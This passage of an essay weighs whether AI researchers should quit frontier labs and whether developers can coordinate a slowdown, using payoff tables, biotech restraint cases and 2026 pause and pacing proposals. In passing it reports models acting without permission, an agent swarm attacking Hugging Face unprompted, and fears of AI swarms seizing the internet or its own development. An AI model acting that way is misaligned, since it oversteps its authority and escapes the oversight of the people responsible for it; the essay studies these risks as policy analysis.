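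Grace gives examples of valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although it was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Researchers in many countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even without an explicit agreement between those countries. The Chinese authorities imprisoned a man who did edit the genes of babies. Grace also mentions that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, when infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

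These examples are good evidence against the idea that somebody always builds whatever is profitable. They are weaker evidence that one person's refusal matters, because the restraint came mostly from regulators, laws and strong taboos. Penicillin, by contrast, shows that a technology can go undeveloped for years because nobody happens to take it up, and then one person's decision can matter a great deal. But by 2026 many people were working on frontier AI.

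Grace also collected arguments against slowing AI. One, which resembles Anthropic's, is that if worried people criticise those who are advancing AI, the most careful companies will listen and the reckless ones will build advanced AI first. This is a real danger if the criticism only affects companies that are already careful, but much less of one if critics persuade a government to apply the same rules to everyone.

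### What one resignation changed

Coxon knew Anthropic's argument and left anyway. In his resignation posts on 8 September 2026, reported by Nolan, he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act as responsibly. He asked researchers at the frontier companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

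The loss of Coxon's research may have delayed AI by minutes or hours, but his resignation had a much larger effect on public debate. His first post had more than 150 million views within about two days, according to Fortune (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged over the following week, helped by calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies.

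Coxon's decision to leave made his warning more believable. He told Axios (2026) that he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain by exaggerating the power of the company's technology. An employee who gives the same warning has a salary, and often shares, which makes it easier to suspect a marketing stunt.

People who had stayed at Anthropic also helped draw attention to Coxon's warning. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) argues that these replies were why the posts spread so widely, since earlier resignations had carried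 a similar warning and reached far fewer people. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024, for example, drew about six million views.

This explanation is plausible, though we can't know what would have happened that week without Hubinger's reply. AI had also become much more capable since 2024, and people had just learned that AI agents had attacked a company, so the public may have been more willing to listen. If paddo is right, we can't divide the credit between Coxon and Hubinger, just as we can't divide it between the two specialists whose project needs both. Coxon's warning needed someone inside to confirm it, and Hubinger would have had nothing to confirm if nobody had left.

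Multiplying the effect of Coxon's resignation by the number of people who could follow him would also be a mistake, because the effect of each resignation may depend on how many came before it. Journalists would probably pay less attention to the twentieth resignation than to the first, but a company can replace one researcher much more easily than half a department. A later resignation may therefore achieve less than Coxon's if few people have left, and more if many have.

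According to paddo, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon wrote that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei wants companies to spend longer on safety while continuing to train new models. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely.

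### The case for staying

Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was doing what it could, but that it still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, infers that Hubinger stays because stopping would leave frontier AI development to whoever worries least. Hubinger's reply to Coxon was about the danger but did not give that reason.

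Working for a company whose technology you think has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone is inconsistent only if leaving would lower that chance more than staying would. For a safety researcher, staying can easily lower it more. Suppose a team of 100 safety researchers lowers the conditional risk by two percentage points. Each member's equal share is 0.02 points, or 0.004 points if replacements would make up four fifths of it.

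Suppose also that she speeds up AI as much as any of the 10,000 researchers does, because safer models sell better, and that each year of delay would let people elsewhere lower the risk by one point. By staying, she brings the system 0.04 days closer, which raises the risk by 0.0001 points, but her safety work lowers it by 40 times as much. Leaving would be better only if the whole team lowered the risk by less than 0.05 points, for example because managers ignored its inconvenient findings.

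The same calculation is less favorable for someone who does capabilities research. Her work speeds up AI development and she does no safety work to offset that, so she has to justify it by her influence over colleagues, what she learns, or what she does with her salary. Grace records two of these arguments. One is that capabilities research is good preparation for alignment work, though this argument gets weaker the longer someone stays in capabilities research. The other is that worried people inside the companies can push for safer decisions.

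Staff have tried to use their influence together. Fortune reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Nolan gives a later figure of more than 1,300. The letter was newsworthy because its signatories were still building AI. If they had all resigned years earlier, they could have signed a similar letter, but companies could have dismissed them more easily as outsiders.

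Nolan reports that, partly in response to these concerns, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. This is some evidence that internal pressure can work. But on 28 August, less than two months after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. We don't know what either company would have done without the letter, and the incidents alone would have given them good reason to investigate.

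### The case for leaving

Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons to continue" at a frontier company, since employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety work there isn't doing enough to slow the race, and that it sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He also rejects the claim that each American company has to develop the technology first because no other company would use it morally. In his view, none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, so replacing one with another makes much less difference than their leaders think.

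If he is right about the last point, the replaceability argument is much weaker. George has a reason to take the weapons job because the other candidate would do more harm. If both candidates would cause the same disaster, taking the job does the world no good, and George has to compare it with whatever else he could do.

Bengio offers researchers an alternative in his non-profit, LawZero, which has no shareholders and is trying to develop AI that is safe by design. In October 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it, and Bengio says that it and similar organisations lack time and people. LawZero is like the other rescue in Parfit's miners example, since a famous frontier company may replace a researcher more easily than a new non-profit can fill a post. Bengio is recruiting, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he could be right about where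 researchers are scarce. Even if he is, a researcher who joins LawZero will achieve little if its approach fails.

People who make the replaceability argument sometimes forget that it also applies to safety research. The wiki page *List of arguments against working on AI safety* includes a "crowded field" argument, that enough people already work on safety to make one more unnecessary. A researcher who says that her safety work is indispensable but that any capabilities work she does is replaceable needs to explain the difference. One possible difference is that companies have stronger commercial reasons to replace someone who improves their product than someone who finds problems with it.

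Safety staff also lend a company legitimacy, which is harder to replace than their labour. A respected researcher who stays gives regulators, customers and new recruits a reason to believe the company is being careful. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes Coxon's departure from Anthropic as especially striking because the company has made responsible development a core part of its identity. If safety staff make a company look safer than it is, the public may tolerate risks it would otherwise reject.

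Amodei's account of recruitment supports this argument. If candidates choose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, then the people who carry out those practices help it hire other staff, including the researchers who make its models more capable. A safety researcher who counts only her technical results will miss this effect. The effect may be good if those recruits would otherwise have joined a less careful company, and bad if they would have stayed out of frontier AI.

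However, staying does not always make a company look safe. In his public reply, Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for the most serious problem it faced. Silent employees lend a company legitimacy more reliably than those who speak openly, so the case for staying is stronger for someone able and willing to contradict her employer in public. Leaving quietly has a similar weakness. If Coxon had resigned without a statement, the company would have lost a researcher, but the public would have learned nothing.

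Benton left Anthropic but continued to work on the same companies from outside. He thinks governments are unlikely to have the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. At METR he hopes to show that independent checks are possible. If he succeeds, he can affect how safe the systems are without helping to make them more powerful. But outside evaluators still depend on people inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's, and somebody at the company has to make sure they get it.

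## Can everyone be brought to hold back?

Coxon's resignation removed one researcher from the race. Anyone who treats "If nobody works on a dangerous AI, it will not be built" as a policy has to explain how to get every developer to stop. Whether they can all be brought to stop depends partly on what each would do if it expected the others to stop.

### Two games

Suppose that only two developers, A and B, could build a certain dangerous AI. If only one builds it, that developer gains 5 and the other loses 3 because its customers leave. If both build it, they divide the market and gain 1 each. Each would lose 20 in a catastrophe, which is a fifth of the total harm, the same share that the selfish developer bore in an earlier example. For simplicity, the risk of catastrophe if the AI is built is the same whether one developer builds it or both do.

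If both developers put the conditional risk at 10%, each expects to lose 2 whenever anybody builds. The table shows what each can expect overall, with A's result first.

| Risk believed to be 10% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, −5 | −1, −1 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A does better by building (3 instead of 0). If B builds, A still does better by building (−1 instead of −5), because the danger exists anyway and building at least earns A some sales. B is in the same position, so both build and get −1, although both would have got 0 if both had held back. A promise to hold back would not help by itself, because each would gain by breaking it.

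Now suppose both developers put the conditional risk at 30%, so each expects to lose 6 whenever anybody builds.

| Risk believed to be 30% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −9, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −9 | −5, −5 |

This is an assurance game. A still prefers to build if B builds, but now prefers to hold back if B does. An agreement to stop could last, because neither side would gain by breaking it first.

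The two tables differ only in how dangerous the developers think the AI is. With these figures, they face a prisoner's dilemma if they put the risk between 5% and 25%, and an assurance game if they put it higher. This is a serious problem for the argument that people should stop warning about AI. If the danger is real, warnings can turn a game in which every developer wants to cheat into one in which they would all rather stop together.

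Both developers have to believe the warning, though. If A puts the risk at 30% and B puts it at 10%, B will build regardless of what A does, and if A knows this, it will build too.

Even two developers who believe the warning need to trust each other. In the second table, A should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that B will. If A believed the risk was 50%, it would need to be only 44% sure. This trust is harder to establish with more developers. If nine others have each promised to stop and each is 95% reliable, the chance that all nine keep their word is 63%.

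Penalties can work even when the developers don't believe the warning. In the first table, building is worth up to 4 more than holding back, so an expected penalty above 4 would stop both developers. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty for being caught has to be above 8.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the frontier developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. The employees' letter of July 2026, which Amodei also signed, described the situation similarly. According to The Decoder's summary, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist yet.

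But when Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos that they would favour a pause if everyone joined, they were describing the second game. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports that in December 2026 Amodei said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries took part, but doubted it would last. He sounds like a player in the second table who is less than 80% sure that the others will hold back. We should be careful with such statements, because a company that would break any agreement can also say it would stop if everyone else did.

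### Mirror life, clones and edited babies

Biologists have already tried to keep everyone from making certain things, most recently mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like gloves, but living things almost always use only one. Their proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, for example, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and in principle someone could assemble an entire bacterium from them.

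In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. The group asked funders not to support such work, though they thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away.

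Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research to restrict, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror cells. Some chemists who work with mirror molecules worry that broad restrictions would block medicines made from them, which are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. One disputed step is building a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. So far restraint has required giving up little, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by now and drug makers don't need one.

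Human cloning has a longer record. Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of babies. Governments tried to negotiate a United Nations treaty but disagreed over whether it should also cover embryos cloned for research, so in 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration. The United States still has no federal ban. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby, but never offered proof.

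There is no good evidence that anyone has cloned a person since, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. They had put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy animals. Few parents would accept those odds for a child who would be a genetic copy of somebody else, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint is due to the law.

Restraint failed in the related case of human gene editing. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines did not allow this, and the organisers of an international summit had said in 2015 that such editing would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support. Several foreign scientists had known or suspected his plans, but none spoke out publicly. A Chinese court sentenced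 him to three years in prison, and China later made such experiments a specific crime.

He needed only a small team, a cheap editing tool and a fertility treatment that clinics offer worldwide. The scientists who disapproved could not stop him by declining to do the same, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. The punishment may have deterred others, but in 2025 an American start-up raised about $30 million to research editing embryos.

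These cases suggest that restraint is easiest when few people want the product, few laboratories could make it, and others can see them trying. It also helps if what is forbidden is easy to define, as it is with cloning a baby. Demand is a much bigger obstacle for AI than in the other cases, because companies are already making billions from AI and a dangerous system may look like a better version of a useful one.

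AI comes closer to meeting the other two conditions. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they need enormous data centres full of chips from a handful of manufacturers. Slowing down is also popular. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll from that autumn in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly.

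### A ban on superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most demanding proposal. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody, whoever built it. If every government believed this, they would all be in a situation like the one in the second table, because winning the race would be worth nothing.

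Yudkowsky and Soares think it should be illegal to run more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also want countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by force if everything else fails.

Researchers at their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and forbids research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's safe AI applications.

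The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of runs above 10^22. Inspectors would check this by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so someone secretly training a banned model on 16 of them would need about two years at full speed without interruption to reach 10^24.

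### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei asked for much less in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants companies to slow down but keep training models. He said he changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

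Under Amodei's plan, each frontier company would first let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, the democracies would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. In his second essay, that November, Amodei also outlined legislation, including a "speed limit" to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely.

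Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed reporting how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which is one reason for outsiders to check it.

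Altman and Musk responded favourably to the September essay, but Karpf did not. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In terms of the first table, Amodei's evaluators raise the chance of catching a violation, but the penalty is still zero unless bad publicity or a new law supplies one.

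METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of how much evaluators can tell the public. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable worry, but it means that rivals have to take METR's word for much of what it found, and a Chinese company deciding whether to trust Anthropic might not be willing to do so.

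Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States is not many years ahead of China, so a slowdown that long probably needs China's agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing the race.

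Whether it makes sense for America to pause first depends on whether it and China are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a pause that sets America back is good evidence that it will keep its side of an agreement, and could give China the confidence to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would use the time to catch up.

### A ceiling on intelligence

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show they had good enough safeguards before passing each one.

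A week earlier, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a way to measure this. Perplexity is a score for how well a model, after pretraining, predicts the next fragment of text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss of OpenAI's models on its private code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, at which point they began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet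 a specific milestone.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic does not mean the same as 0.8 at OpenAI. He also thought the measure would be easy to game.

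His most important objection is that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904. But on a capabilities index that Anthropic uses, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5, because OpenAI gave o1 much more trial-and-error training. If companies limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into this later training, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

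The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay says who would check the figures, whereas Kaplan suggests evaluators inside the companies. In July, Altman had proposed an international body modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and said it could guard against commercial pressure to race (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Such a body could check the figures if governments created it.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal for limits that move "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh if a developer can fail to show that its safeguards are good enough, but he has a point if the developer is the one who judges them.

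### What governments have agreed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei was more positive, noting that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

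That month the American government also announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, after Trump met President Xi Jinping. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, reporting on the talks, found no written statement that included this.

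These agreements do not require anyone to stop, set no threshold, and give inspectors nothing to check, but they may still be useful. Fear of a rival's hidden progress helped drive the race for the hydrogen bomb, and a government that hears promptly about the other side's accidents has less reason to assume the worst. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for handling rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. This work would give the two governments a starting point if they later decide they want a treaty.

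### Can inspectors keep up with better algorithms?

A limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve, because developers learn to do more with the same number of operations. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have been the main cause of recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. The draft treaty's limit is 10^24, a hundredth of that. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then in just over four years developers could do with 10^24 operations what takes 10^26 today. If they became six times as efficient every year, it would take about two and a half years.

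The treaty addresses this by stopping research that produces better algorithms. This is much harder to check than a limit on chips, since a new algorithm can fit in a notebook. But researchers usually need large experiments to test whether an idea works at scale, and those experiments use the chips that inspectors are counting. Inspectors could also interview researchers and protect those who report violations, though protection may not be enough. He Jiankui's colleagues abroad kept quiet even though they had little to fear from the Chinese government.

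Inspectors could measure what models can do instead of how much computing power went into them. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A capability test also has the same weakness as LeCun's plan to stop at deployment, because somebody has to build the model before anyone can test it.

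No inspection system would catch everything, but it only needs to make cheating risky enough to deter developers, or make honest developers confident enough to hold back. A secret project that takes five years and has a fair chance of being discovered is much less tempting than one that takes six months.

### Who would hold the power?

An agreement to stop gives somebody the authority to decide who may train AI, and they could abuse it. The agreement could also protect the leading companies, since their rivals would not be allowed to overtake them. Karpf, who distrusts self-regulation by companies with so much at stake, points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Altman and Brockman argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

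The usual reply is that a race could concentrate power even more, by giving it all to the winner. Amodei says that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why we should expect America to keep control of an AI that powerful.

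A treaty that bound both countries would keep either from gaining that advantage. The worst arrangement would stop companies but exempt secret government projects, because a few officials might then control the only superintelligence. An agreement's exemptions could therefore matter as much as its thresholds.

### What would a delay cost?

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If advanced AI would speed up medicine as much as Amodei expects, people will die because of any delay, including people who had no say in it.

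We can roughly compare the harm of delay with the danger of extinction. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths. Each year of delay would then lead to 20 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by more than 2.5 points.

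Someone who agrees with Hubinger that the chance is above 10% could easily think a ten-year delay worthwhile. For someone who puts it at 1%, a delay of more than four years would not be worthwhile even if it removed the danger completely. Both would also have to believe that researchers could use the time to make AI safer, because otherwise the 20 million people a year would die for no benefit.
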